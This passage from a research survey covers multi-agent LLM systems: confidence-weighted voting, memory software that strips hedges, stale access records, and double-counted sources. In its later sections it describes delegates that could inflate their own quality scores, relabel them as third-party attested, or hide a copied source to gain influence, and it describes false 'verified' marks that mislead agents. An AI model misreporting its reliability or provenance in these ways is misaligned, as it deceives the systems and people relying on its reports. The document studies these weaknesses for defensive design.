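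In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. They recounted the votes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B teams under different rules, and weighting votes by stated confidence gave practically the same results as a plain vote.

The reason is that the model's stated confidence hardly varied. Qwen gave a score of 85 or more for almost every answer, although on its own it correctly answered only 56% of the hard multiple-choice questions, 30% of the graduate-level science questions and 10% of the hard arithmetic problems. If all scores lie between 85 and 100, weighting votes by confidence can overturn a one-vote majority only in teams of at least 13. In a team of 13, this happens only if nearly all members of the majority give a score of 85 and nearly all members of the minority give 100. In smaller teams,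 the weights can only break ties.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried three rules based on token probabilities, which vary more than stated scores. One weighted each vote by its probability, another dropped the least confident quarter of the votes, and the third took the most confident answer. On average, these rules moved accuracy up or down by less than 1.3 points, and never by more than about 5. When 30 copies of Qwen worked on hard arithmetic, taking the most confident answer beat the plain vote by 2.4 points.

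### What makes a weight worth using

The results can be reconciled because confidence matters in a vote only when delegates disagree, and it then has to be higher for the right answer than for the wrong one *on the same question*. Ordinary measures of discrimination do not test this.

Suppose two copies of a model answer equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each reports 90% confidence on the easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and reports 60% on the hard ones and gets 60% right. Their calibration is perfect and their AUROC is a respectable 0.70, but their confidence is useless for choosing between them when they disagree, because both report the same number on any given question. Their confidence does show which questions are hard, which helps someone decide whether to rely on the final answer, as in Stan and Napoletano's council.

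As in the worked calculation, it also matters how unequal the delegates are. Among copies of one model, any gain has to come from confidence in particular answers. Zhu and colleagues obtained such a gain by training. Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams had neither the training nor any variation in stated confidence, and the scores had no effect. Stan and Napoletano's models differed slightly, with measured reliabilities of 74%, 68% and 68%, and knowing this improved results by a point or two. Phi and GPT-4o-mini were 13 points apart on BIGGSM, and calibrated scores strongly affected which model prevailed.

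When delegates differ in accuracy, a few dozen questions with known answers may be enough to show which one to prefer, as in routing. Stated confidence is worth adding if it also varies from answer to answer. A developer can use the same questions to measure how often each delegate is right and, when two disagree, how often the right one has the higher confidence score. If that second rate is close to 50%, the scores add nothing to a vote, and if it is below 50%, the system should hide them.

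Confidence was also more useful after the first round than later. On MMLU, using Platt-scaled confidence to choose between GPT-4o-mini's and Phi's first answers raised accuracy by 3.3 points over choosing at random, but by only 0.7 points a round later. Alone, the two models were right on 76.3% and 78.2% of these questions, so picking the more confident first answer would give about 80.6%. That matches the 80.5% of a full three-round debate without scores, with a third as many answers. The complete ConfMAD debate reached 83.5%. A synthesizer that reads independent answers once is likewise choosing among first-round answers.

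All the models in these tests of confidence date from 2024 or early 2025, and the size of the effects may not carry over to the models of late 2026. Better models could be more reliable at giving low confidence to their wrong answers. They may also disagree less often, which would leave fewer questions for confidence to decide. Bertalanič and Fortuna had five copies of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, debate hard multiple-choice questions, though they did not test weighted votes with it. The model was right 87% of the time on its own. Two copies gave different answers on about 7% of questions before the debate and about 1.4% after it. After the debate, a confidence score that always favoured the right copy could therefore improve accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points over choosing between two copies at random, compared with up to 3.6 points before it.

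## Memory that turns hedged remarks into facts

In the debates and votes above, readers saw a model's confidence as the model had stated it. In many agent systems, a language model first condenses what users and agents say into short notes, which other agents read days or months later. Suppose the delegate that searched the old correspondence in the contract case reports that the company can probably leave without a penalty, but that it hasn't seen the amendment. If the note reads "The company can leave without a penalty", the synthesizer gets an overconfident record, even though the delegate was honest and nobody claimed to have verified the answer.

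In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon studied how this happens in mem0 and LangMem, two software packages that give agents a long-term memory.

### From conversation to stored fact

Both packages use a language model to pick out statements from a conversation that may be useful later and rewrite each one as a short, self-contained sentence. When an agent later deals with the same subject, the software retrieves the matching sentences and puts them in the agent's prompt without the original conversation.

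In one test, a user complaining about a broken coffee machine mentioned in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday". The note in mem0 read "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which looks like an entry in a personnel file.

The five messages in this test were casual, but none contained a hedge such as "probably" or "apparently", although Kwon describes such remarks as hedged. Kwon counted a note as "de-hedged" if it had no marker of uncertainty, even though the original messages had none either. The test therefore shows that the packages drop the speaker and the informal tone, but it doesn't show that they drop hedges.

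Other tests used real hedges. Kwon gave Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph with dates, remarks about twelve invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did turn rumours into facts in 11 of 12 cases. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) then gave mem0 ten pieces of hearsay. It stored eight, and a program that looks for lost qualifications flagged five of those. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a promotion "around late July or early August 2026", a date that was not in the message. The program also wrongly flagged one of five notes made from confident statements, so its count is approximate.

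How common the problem is depends on the material. In the same paper, Kwon examined notes that would mislead a later reader. Of 20 such notes from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. Only 2 of the 29 from business emails had, and the other 27 contained claims that the emails didn't support. For a system that mostly handles business email, unsupported claims are a bigger risk than lost hedges.

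*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that as notes went through repeated rounds of consolidation, more and more of them changed an event's date or its status as planned, uncertain or real. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a note that she "is actively building" it.

### A role that went out of date

Kwon wrote four conversations, none involving a rumour or an attacker, in which a user mentions early on that Alice has become an admin, followed by unrelated talk. Alice later loses the role and is only a viewer. An access-control agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads the stored notes and decides whether to grant her requests, deny them or escalate them to a human.

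When the conversation included the correction, both packages updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When Alice lost the role in a conversation that the memory never received, both packages kept the note about her promotion. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

The user told the truth, the software's note was correct when written, and the agent's decision was reasonable given the only information it had. Kwon acknowledges that the grants were wrong because the experiment defined them that way. But a note's wording stays the same while the chance that it is still true falls, and the same applies to a "verified" label that was accurate when it was added. If 3% of roles change each month, a correct note about someone's role has a chance of 0.97^24, or about 48%, of still being right after two years.

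The mem0 note in the example gives a date, so Kwon's claim that the stored fact carries no trace of its age isn't quite right. LangMem's note says "last week", which is worse than no date once a few weeks have passed. The agent granted the requests in both cases, so a date alone did not make it cautious.

The experiment also doesn't show that rewriting caused these errors, because Kwon didn't repeat it with a memory that keeps conversations word for word. A literal copy of "Alice made admin" would be just as outdated. Kwon did compare the two kinds of memory in a related test with a planted false remark about Alice's promotion. With word-for-word memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted no requests, apparently because it identified the remark as an aside. The other four models wrongly granted 72% of requests, the same share as with mem0.

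Rewriting removes some of the words that would warn a reader that a fact may expire. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave mem0 128 statements containing "for now" and 128 containing "at the moment". It dropped "for now" from 91 statements and "at the moment" from 104, usually leaving only a date. Rewriting also often changed "I am working at Corvida", which suggests a job that may be temporary, to "The user works at Corvida". In 210 of 381 matched pairs, three models that wrote notes made this kind of change while leaving the plain "I work" version alone. They never changed only the plain version to the "am working" form.

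This difference in wording can affect what a reader does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, acted on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes without first asking the user. Some other models showed no difference, and one did this more often with "is working" notes.

Kwon's successful correction was also easy, since the user said outright that Alice had lost the role. People often only imply a change, for example by mentioning a new job in another city. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such scenarios and found that models often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions they were asked.

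### What the reading model responds to

A rewritten note differs from the original remark in both source and wording. To find out which matters, Kwon skipped the memory software and put different versions of the same false claim, that Alice is an admin, directly into the agent's prompt. The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Version of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
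|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests. The agents granted everything an admin may have and refused only what requires an owner, so they believed the flat claim completely. Naming a user as the source clearly changed only Haiku's decisions. A false claim worked just as well in the other direction. When Alice was an admin but a flat note listed her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied all her requests.

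Hedging a claim usually kept models from acting on it, but the word "reportedly" did not. Four of the five models granted 81% of requests when told that Alice is "reportedly" an admin, and Llama granted 68%. In their written reasons for 19 such grants, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay.

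Kwon constructed the test scenarios, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in real use. The models also ran at temperature 0, where they pick the most probable next word. Kwon repeated part of the test at 0.7, where the choice is partly random. Flat claims had the same effect as before, but when the claim was hedged with "probably", Sonnet wrongly granted 27% of the requests above Alice's level, up from none. Hedges may therefore protect less well in ordinary use than the zeros in the table suggest.

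Kwon also tested the claim with the words "Verified by IT" added, and with three other false authorities. All five models wrongly granted 83% of requests in each case. The flat statement already had its full effect without a "verified" mark, so the mark added nothing. This suggests that the inflated 0.99 in Prakash's experiment might have done its harm even without the false report of a check.

But Kwon's agent had only one piece of information, whereas Prakash's synthesizer had three delegates' opinions. A mark may matter more when sources conflict, as they did in Su and colleagues' test with swapped trust labels. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites studies in which models preferred institutional sources to individuals and deferred more readily to an answer credited to a "human expert". So an unhedged claim can mislead an agent without a false mark, but a false mark could still determine which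 delegate a synthesizer believes when they disagree.

### Warning tags and instructions to distrust

A warning is the obvious remedy if flat wording misleads the reader. Kwon tested two kinds of warning on a second agent that approves expenses. The agent received a figure for the remaining budget that was too high, so if it trusted the figure, it would approve expenses that the project couldn't afford.

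The passive tag stated that the figure was recorded earlier and "was never reconciled". The distrust instruction called the figure unreliable and told the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it. Kwon also tested both wordings on the access-control agent with a *correct* record, where escalating is a mistake. All results are percentages.

| Model | Wrong approvals, plain figure | Wrong approvals, passive tag | Wrong approvals, distrust instruction | Correct access record, escalated with passive tag | Correct access record, escalated with distrust instruction |
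|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 6 | 0 | 42 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 19 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66 | 34 | 6 | 19 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 66 | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The passive tag prevented most errors on the Claude models and about half on Llama, but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. The distrust instruction stopped nearly all errors on every model. But it also made every model escalate every request when the record was correct (last column), although all five had decided those requests correctly without a warning.

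Kwon concludes that agents ignore a tag attached to a confident statement and respond only when the statement itself is tentative. The budget results don't fully fit this conclusion. In a separate test of wording, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen made no wrong approvals when the prompt described the figure as recorded but never reconciled, which is nearly the same information the tag gave. Small differences in phrasing or set-up seem to matter a great deal, so a developer can't assume that a tag that worked in one prompt will work in another.

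The alternative is to keep the hedge when writing the note. Kwon instructed the extracting model never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. On hearsay, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Notes from confident, well-founded statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them. Kwon also found in *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) that a labelled field for certainty survives compression more often than a remark in brackets. Keeping the hedge helps only if the original remark was tentative, so it doesn't help with a confident lie or a stale fact that the user had rightly stated without a hedge.

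### Why one warning cannot sort the records

A warning that accompanies every record gives the agent no information about which records are wrong. It can only make the agent act less often. Suppose a share s of the records is right, acting on a right one gains G, acting on a wrong one costs L, and escalating has no gain or cost. If the agent acts on a share a of the records, whether they are right or wrong, the average result per record is

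a × [s × G − (1 − s) × L]

The warning changes only a, not the expression in brackets, so making the agent act on only half of the records is never the best policy. With 90% of records right, a gain of 1 and a loss of 5, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The agent should then act on every record, and a warning that stops half of its actions halves the benefit. With a loss of 20, the bracket is −1.1, and the agent should act on none.

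*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly on seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers built 350 pairs of cases in which an agent had the same memory and task. In one case, the user had stated the remembered fact, so the agent was supposed to act on it. In the other, the fact came from a source that didn't entitle the agent to act, such as an outside document.

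| What the agent received with the memory | Forbidden actions carried out | Required actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| A general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The source, named in the text of the memory | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| An accurate label for each record | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The general warning reduced right and wrong actions by almost the same amount. Naming the source helped somewhat, which qualifies Kwon's finding that the source makes no difference. Accurate labels prevented most forbidden actions without reducing required ones, because the labels differed between the two cases.

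These labels recorded whether a source authorized the agent to act, which is easier to establish than whether a claim is true. Software can usually determine whether a statement came from the user or from a document, but it can't detect from the note about Alice that she has since lost her role.

### A second source

The agent needs information from outside the memory to detect that the note about Alice is out of date. Kwon gave the access-control agent a company directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory listed her as an admin. In the prompt, Kwon described the directory as authoritative and told the agent to check the memory against it. Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama each decided all 30 requests correctly and escalated none. The agent also followed the directory when the memory carried no warning, so the improvement came from the directory, not from the instruction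 to distrust the memory.

Kwon designed the test so that the directory was correct. The test therefore doesn't cover a directory that is out of date, or one whose entry comes from the same remark as the note (a later section covers sources that aren't independent). The agent also has to recognize which source is current, and two other studies show how it can fail to do so.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current entry from an authoritative source, such as a calendar listing a meeting in Room B, together with an old note listing Room A. The version with 8 billion parameters never followed the old note when it carried no misleading cues, but always followed it in the most misleading condition, where the note had a newer date than the calendar entry. Across all combinations of cues, a newer date made this model 56 percentage points more likely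 to follow the note, while an official-sounding source added 14. Memory software that invents dates, as mem0 did with the rumour about Alice, could therefore undermine the second source. The largest models in the study were more sensitive to the date than the smallest one, though models larger than these may be harder to fool.

Several undated versions of the same fact can also confuse a model that reads them, because it can't tell which one to trust. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) compared two memory systems that returned the same statement first for each of 468 questions. One had deleted outdated versions, and the other returned them alongside the current one. Without dates, the extra versions lowered the accuracy of two reading models by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

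### Confidence picked up from an upstream answer

Confidence can also grow without a memory when one agent reads another's answer. Liu (2026) tested this in *The Civilization Framework* with Claude Opus 5 on 53 factual questions. In the main conditions, the model could search the web but not open pages or run code, which made most of the questions too hard for it. Some prompts included another agent's answer, and the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

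| What the model received | Right answers | Adopted the wrong answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other answer | 32.5% | – | 45.5 |
| A wrong answer first | 34.0% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
| A wrong answer first, marked unverified | 33.5% | 49.5% | 63.6 |
| A wrong answer after giving its own | 37.8% | 31.6% | 63.4 |
| The right answer first | 99.5% | – | 77.2 |

Showing the model a wrong answer first raised its confidence by almost 24 points but hardly changed its accuracy, so the gap between the two grew from 13 to 35 points. The model adopted the wrong answer in more than half of the trials, but it would usually have been wrong anyway, so the main harm was the added confidence. A synthesizer that adds up confidence would give the answers from these trials about 50% more weight, although they were hardly more accurate.

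Confidence also became a poor guide to whether the other agent had been right. It averaged 77.2 after a right answer and 69.2 after a wrong one, a difference of 8 points, while accuracy differed by more than 65 points. The 69.2 is inflated, although nothing in the set-up rewarded the model for reporting high confidence.

The warning was more detailed than Kwon's passive tag. It gave the source, labeled the answer as unverified and asserted without evidence, and instructed the model to treat it as a hypothesis. But it reduced adoption of the wrong answer by less than 5 points, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of Liu's two planned analyses.

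Liu tested only one model, on questions chosen because the model couldn't answer them from memory or from the first page of search results. The model exceeded its search limit more often than the study plan allowed, so Liu treats every result as exploratory. The prompts also differed in length, which may explain part of the difference between seeing an answer first and seeing it later.

The largest difference came when the model could also open pages and run code to check. It then adopted the wrong answer in only 4.2% of trials, and 95.3% of its answers were right.

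## Several reports that rest on one source

The company directory could correct the agent's outdated note about Alice because its entry came from a different source. If both records had come from the same remark, they would have agreed, but their agreement would have added no evidence. A provenance record can reveal a shared source if it includes each answer's *source ancestry*, the documents or observations on which the answer ultimately rests. Accurate provenance can help a synthesizer most here, because neither the answers nor their confidence scores contain this information.

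### Five readers of one memo

Suppose five delegates read the same internal memo about the supplier contract, and each reports with 70% confidence that the company can leave without a penalty. Such memos are right 70% of the time, and the delegates read this one correctly. If a penalty and no penalty were equally likely beforehand, the first report raises the probability of no penalty to 70%. The other four repeat the same evidence, so the probability should stay at 70%.

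A synthesizer that treats the reports as independent multiplies their odds, as the formula for weighted votes does:

(0.70 / 0.30)⁵ = 69.2, which is a probability of 69.2 / 70.2 = 98.6%

The chance of a mistake seems to fall from 30% to 1.4%, although nobody has looked at anything new.

The error can also reverse the decision. Suppose a sixth delegate reads the signed amendment, is right 90% of the time and answers no, which divides the odds of yes by 9. The odds of yes are then 7.7 (a probability of 88%) if the synthesizer counts five independent reports for yes, but 0.26 (21%) if it counts the memo once.

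Every confidence score in this example is accurate, so better calibration wouldn't help. The combining model can use the scores to decide how much weight each report deserves, but it also needs to know which reports share a source to decide how many to count separately.

The synthesizer can't tell from the answers alone whether reports share a source. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for two agreeing reports that are each 70% reliable. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many, and Bara's "epistemic Sybils" are extra reports that add no information.) The synthesizer should be 70% confident in the shared answer if the second report is a copy and 84.5% confident if it is independent. Any single figure it gives will be at least 7.2 points off in one of the two cases. With five reports, this unavoidable error grows to 14.3 points.

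A synthesizer given the rate of copying could do somewhat better, but it would have to treat unanimity as a warning of possible copying. Five independent delegates who are each right 70% of the time all agree on only 17% of questions, while five copies always agree. If half of all groups consist of copies, a unanimous group is right only 74% of the time.

### Varying reports and sources separately

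Bara tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model in the class of Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Each test world had a fictional company whose true quarterly revenue was drawn from a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model had to calculate the total from a memo that gave one business segment directly, the second as a percentage of the first, and the third as growth over the previous quarter. The total implied by the memo had its own error (standard deviation 50). Because the companies were invented, the model couldn't know the answer from training, and its guesses without a memo were close to useless.

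Two formulas then combined the model's estimates. The naive one treated every report as independent, and the other accounted for which reports came from the same memo. Each produced an estimate and an interval that should contain the true revenue in 95% of worlds. Coverage is the share of the 300 test worlds in which the interval contained the true revenue.

| Reports | Memos | Coverage, naive | Coverage, with ancestry | Typical error, naive | Typical error, with ancestry |
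|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% | 94% | 63 | 63 |
| 16 | 1 | 40% | 86% | 83 | 67 |
| 32 | 1 | 26% | at least 85% | 84 | 67 |
| 16 | 16 | 93% | 93% | 23 | 23 |

(The typical error is the root mean square error. Bara gives it for the last row, and the other values follow from the published scores.)

With 32 reports on one memo, the naive formula's interval missed the true revenue in about three worlds out of four. Its estimates also became less accurate as reports accumulated, because the reports outweighed almost entirely what the formula knew at the start. Both formulas started from the knowledge that revenues are usually around 500, which helps correct the estimate when the model has misread a memo. The naive formula lost that correction in the same way that the five readers of the memo outweighed the amendment.

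The last row shows that having many reports does no harm by itself. Each of the 16 reports there had its own memo, so the assumption of independence was correct and the two formulas did equally well.

### What a second reading adds

Counting each source exactly once would be right if the delegates never misread it. If they do, a second reading can correct mistakes in the first, although no number of readings can correct the memo. For m reports whose errors all have the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent reports is

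m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

This formula gives m when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. Bara shows that it is exact when the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large and equally correlated. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes this kind of discount for systems that combine many sources. Each piece of evidence carries a provenance field, and the system groups evidence with a shared origin and reduces the weight of each group.

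In Bara's test, the shared memo alone would give a correlation of 0.33, so 32 reports would be worth about 2.8 independent ones. But the formula with ancestry still became overconfident as the number of reports grew, because it treated reading errors as independent. The model tended to make the same errors each time it read the same memo, and these errors had a correlation of 0.72. Including them raises the total correlation to 0.81, which makes 32 reports worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

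With this correction, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Bara tried the correction only after the simpler version failed, and so calls the result exploratory, but estimated the 0.72 from 100 separate worlds. To set the weights, the system therefore needs both a list of sources and an estimate of how similarly its delegates misread them. Delegates that run the same model may misread them in very similar ways.

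Bara also discloses that the pilot missed one of its preregistered criteria, which set how informative the reports had to be. Bara traced the shortfall to the model's poor arithmetic rather than to unclear memos, and went ahead with the study. The exact figures are therefore specific to a model that often miscalculates, but this doesn't weaken the main finding. A model that never miscalculated would produce 32 identical reports, and counting them as 32 independent pieces of evidence would be at least as wrong. The study used only one model and one kind of document.

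### Similar wording is a poor guide to ancestry

If nobody recorded the sources, a developer might merge reports that sound alike. Bara tested a program that computed an embedding of each report's written reasons, grouped similar reports, and counted each group as one report.

In each of 200 worlds, four reports came either from one memo or from four. After the model gave its estimates, Bara replaced the written reasons with standard texts, worded either similarly or differently. Different wording raised the number of groups the program found by 1.43 on average. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.04, which could be chance. When all four reports came from one memo, coverage was 12.5 percentage points lower with different wording than with similar wording.

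Changing the program's threshold couldn't fix this. At a threshold chosen to balance the errors, the program wrongly merged 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but sounded alike, and wrongly separated 85% of the pairs that came from one memo but sounded different. At every other threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

Since the standard texts were unrelated to the memos, this method was almost bound to fail, and Bara describes the test as deliberately artificial. Real texts contain more clues. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had near-copies from another outlet. Their text comparison recognized 92% of reprints with small edits, but none of 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A check for new names, dates and figures caught 81 to 91% of the reworded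 articles, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. However, it recognized only 17% of the cases where journalists had written their own versions of the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details. Summaries that delegates write of one document for different purposes may be just as hard to match.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

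Many systems use agreement among agents as their confidence score. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, warn that agents with the same biases make the same mistakes, which then look like strong agreement. Their method lowers the confidence in a claim when the agents disagree about the facts. It then uses a procedure called Learn-Then-Test to set the confidence a claim needs to be accepted. The procedure tries cut-offs on claims already known to be true or false and keeps those for which a statistical test supports an error rate below a chosen limit.

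The method guarantees a limit on the expected false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. With the limit set at 2%, it found 71.7% of the true claims, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods. The penalty for disagreement thus lets the system accept more claims under the same limit.

But a penalty for disagreement can't lower confidence in a mistake that all the agents share. If unanimous claims are wrong more than 2% of the time, a system that scores claims only by agreement has to reject everything to stay within the limit. In Stan and Napoletano's test, a council of three models was wrong in 18% of its unanimous verdicts. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), which describes a similar method, also points out the opposite problem, that a correct fact mentioned by only one agent, which could be the amendment in the contract case, gets a poor score because the others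 are silent.

Guarantees of this kind also require new cases to resemble those used for calibration. If a developer sets the cut-off using delegates that search separately and later gives them all the same document, the developer can no longer rely on the guarantee.

### Whether language models use ancestry data

Bara's combiners were formulas, but Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave the same kind of problem to language models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. The models received six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact right answer.

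Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability within 0.001 of the right one in all but one or two cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from the same source were worth, how many Haiku effectively counted them as, and Haiku's average squared error. The last column is for prompts with an added instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

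| Correlation within a source | True worth of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error | Error when told to count each source once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The instruction to count each source once nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies, but tripled it when the reports shared only a source label and their errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which raised their error from almost zero to 0.044 when the errors were independent. The instruction therefore helps a synthesizer that overcounts copies but harms one that already weighs them correctly.

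The prompts in this test were unusually complete. In ordinary material, a model may recognize a shared source and still ignore it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on reports of medical trials. When asked directly which of two papers came from a new trial, the model was right in all ten attempts on each of three topics. But when a separate prompt asked it to assess the evidence, it counted a second paper on the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic.

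For two further topics, Krishna and colleagues added trial identifiers and told the model to group papers by trial. With this change, GPT-5.5 went from making the mistake in four of five attempts to making it in none, and it still gave credit to papers from new trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the mistake every time even with the grouping. These few topics can't show how common the mistake is, but they show that a model can make it even when the prompt includes which trial each paper came from.

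Models can also overreact to it. Metales and colleagues invented claims about people who don't exist and asked four models whether the claims were true. The table gives the percentage of these claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that all reprint one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| Phi-4 | 21 | 90 | 82 |
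| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

A model that used the note correctly would treat three reprints as one report, so the last column would match the first. Llama and Phi-4 almost entirely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell far below its own figure for a single report, and the model also rejected all the true claims. It treated the note as a reason for distrust rather than a correction to the count, much as Kwon's agents escalated correct records when told to distrust them. As with weighted votes, having an ordinary program do the counting avoids both faults.

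### When the ancestry data are wrong

Errors in ancestry data can make the synthesizer too confident or not confident enough. If the records list five sources for the five readers of one memo, the synthesizer again assigns 98.6% confidence. If the five reports are independent but the records list one source, it assigns only 70%, and in the example with the amendment it recommends staying when leaving is 88% likely to be right.

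Even rare mistakes in recording shared sources matter, because copies agree much more often than independent reports do. Suppose 5% of the groups recorded as having five separate sources actually share one. Unanimous groups with this label are then right 92% of the time instead of 98.6%, so they are wrong almost six times as often as they would be if the records were correct. Sending more copies can also easily defeat a partly reliable detector. Metales and colleagues measured a 92% detection rate for edited reprints. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and each missed copy looks like a new source.

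Some shared origins don't appear in any record. Two delegates may cite different documents that both rely on a third, or their models may have learned the same misconception in training. As Bara points out, provenance can reveal a common source, but separate source lists can't prove that two reports are independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research. Several papers may each suggest that a model is unlikely to be scheming, but if they all rely on the same theory of how such models behave, their combined support is weaker than it looks.

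Delegates may also have a reason to hide a shared source. If independent reports get more weight, a delegate gains influence by leaving out the article it copied from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the prompt authenticates that source. Honest agents can also obscure where evidence came from. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), they sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. A system can avoid part of this problem by logging which documents it gave each delegate and which pages each one opened, instead of asking delegates for their sources.

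When Metales and colleagues falsely labelled identical copies as independent, none of the four models accepted significantly more claims. But when they falsely labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. Someone could therefore suppress a well-supported finding by labelling the reports that support it as copies.

When the origin of reports is unknown, Bara suggests methods that stay cautious however correlated the reports are. A crude version is to count all reports of unknown origin as one. This prevents false certainty but also discards real corroboration. In the example of five independent delegates, it gives 70% confidence instead of 98.6%.

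## What a verification field must record

A log of the pages a delegate opened is harder to falsify than the delegate's own list of sources, because other software writes the log. The sample record from the contract case lacks this protection because the delegate itself writes "performed: true" and "status: passed".

### The extended LDP record

In the paper that contains the routing simulation, Prakash also proposes a richer record for LDP. Every quality score gets one of four claim types:

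| Claim type | Who establishes the score |
|---|---|
| self_claimed | The delegate |
| runtime_observed | The software that runs the delegates, from recent tasks, with the newest counting most |
| issuer_attested | A trusted third party, such as an organization's evaluation service, which has to give its identity and a date |
| externally_benchmarked | An outside testing service, using standardized tasks |

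Each score applies to one skill, so a delegate can have a benchmarked score for writing code and only a self-claimed one for creative writing. Prakash recommends that routers give a self-claimed 0.95 less weight than a benchmarked 0.85 for the same skill.

Each result gets one of five verification statuses: unverified, self_verified, peer_verified, tool_verified or human_verified. The record can also contain evidence references and a lineage, which lists the delegates that handled the result. This improves on recording only "true" because a reader can at least distinguish a delegate's check of its own answer from a human review.

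The five statuses mix up who did the check and how, so if a delegate runs a program on its own answer, both self_verified and tool_verified fit. None of them means that a check found a fault, so a failed result could be labelled "unverified", the same as results that nobody has checked. The status also doesn't identify which statement the check covered.

A delegate can write "human_verified" as easily as "passed". Prakash acknowledges that LDP has no infrastructure for attestation and leaves issuer identities, signatures and expiry rules to future work. This undermines his claim that a router is immune to the provenance paradox if it trusts only issuer-attested or benchmarked scores. As long as the router can't authenticate the issuer, a delegate that inflates its score to 0.95 only has to change the score's type from self_claimed to issuer_attested.

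### Separate roles for delegate, checker and reader

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a useful vocabulary for this problem. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) describes how one computer can find out whether another is in a trustworthy state. It defines three main roles. An *attester* produces evidence about itself. A *verifier* appraises that evidence under a policy and issues a result. A *relying party* applies its own policy to the result and decides what to do.

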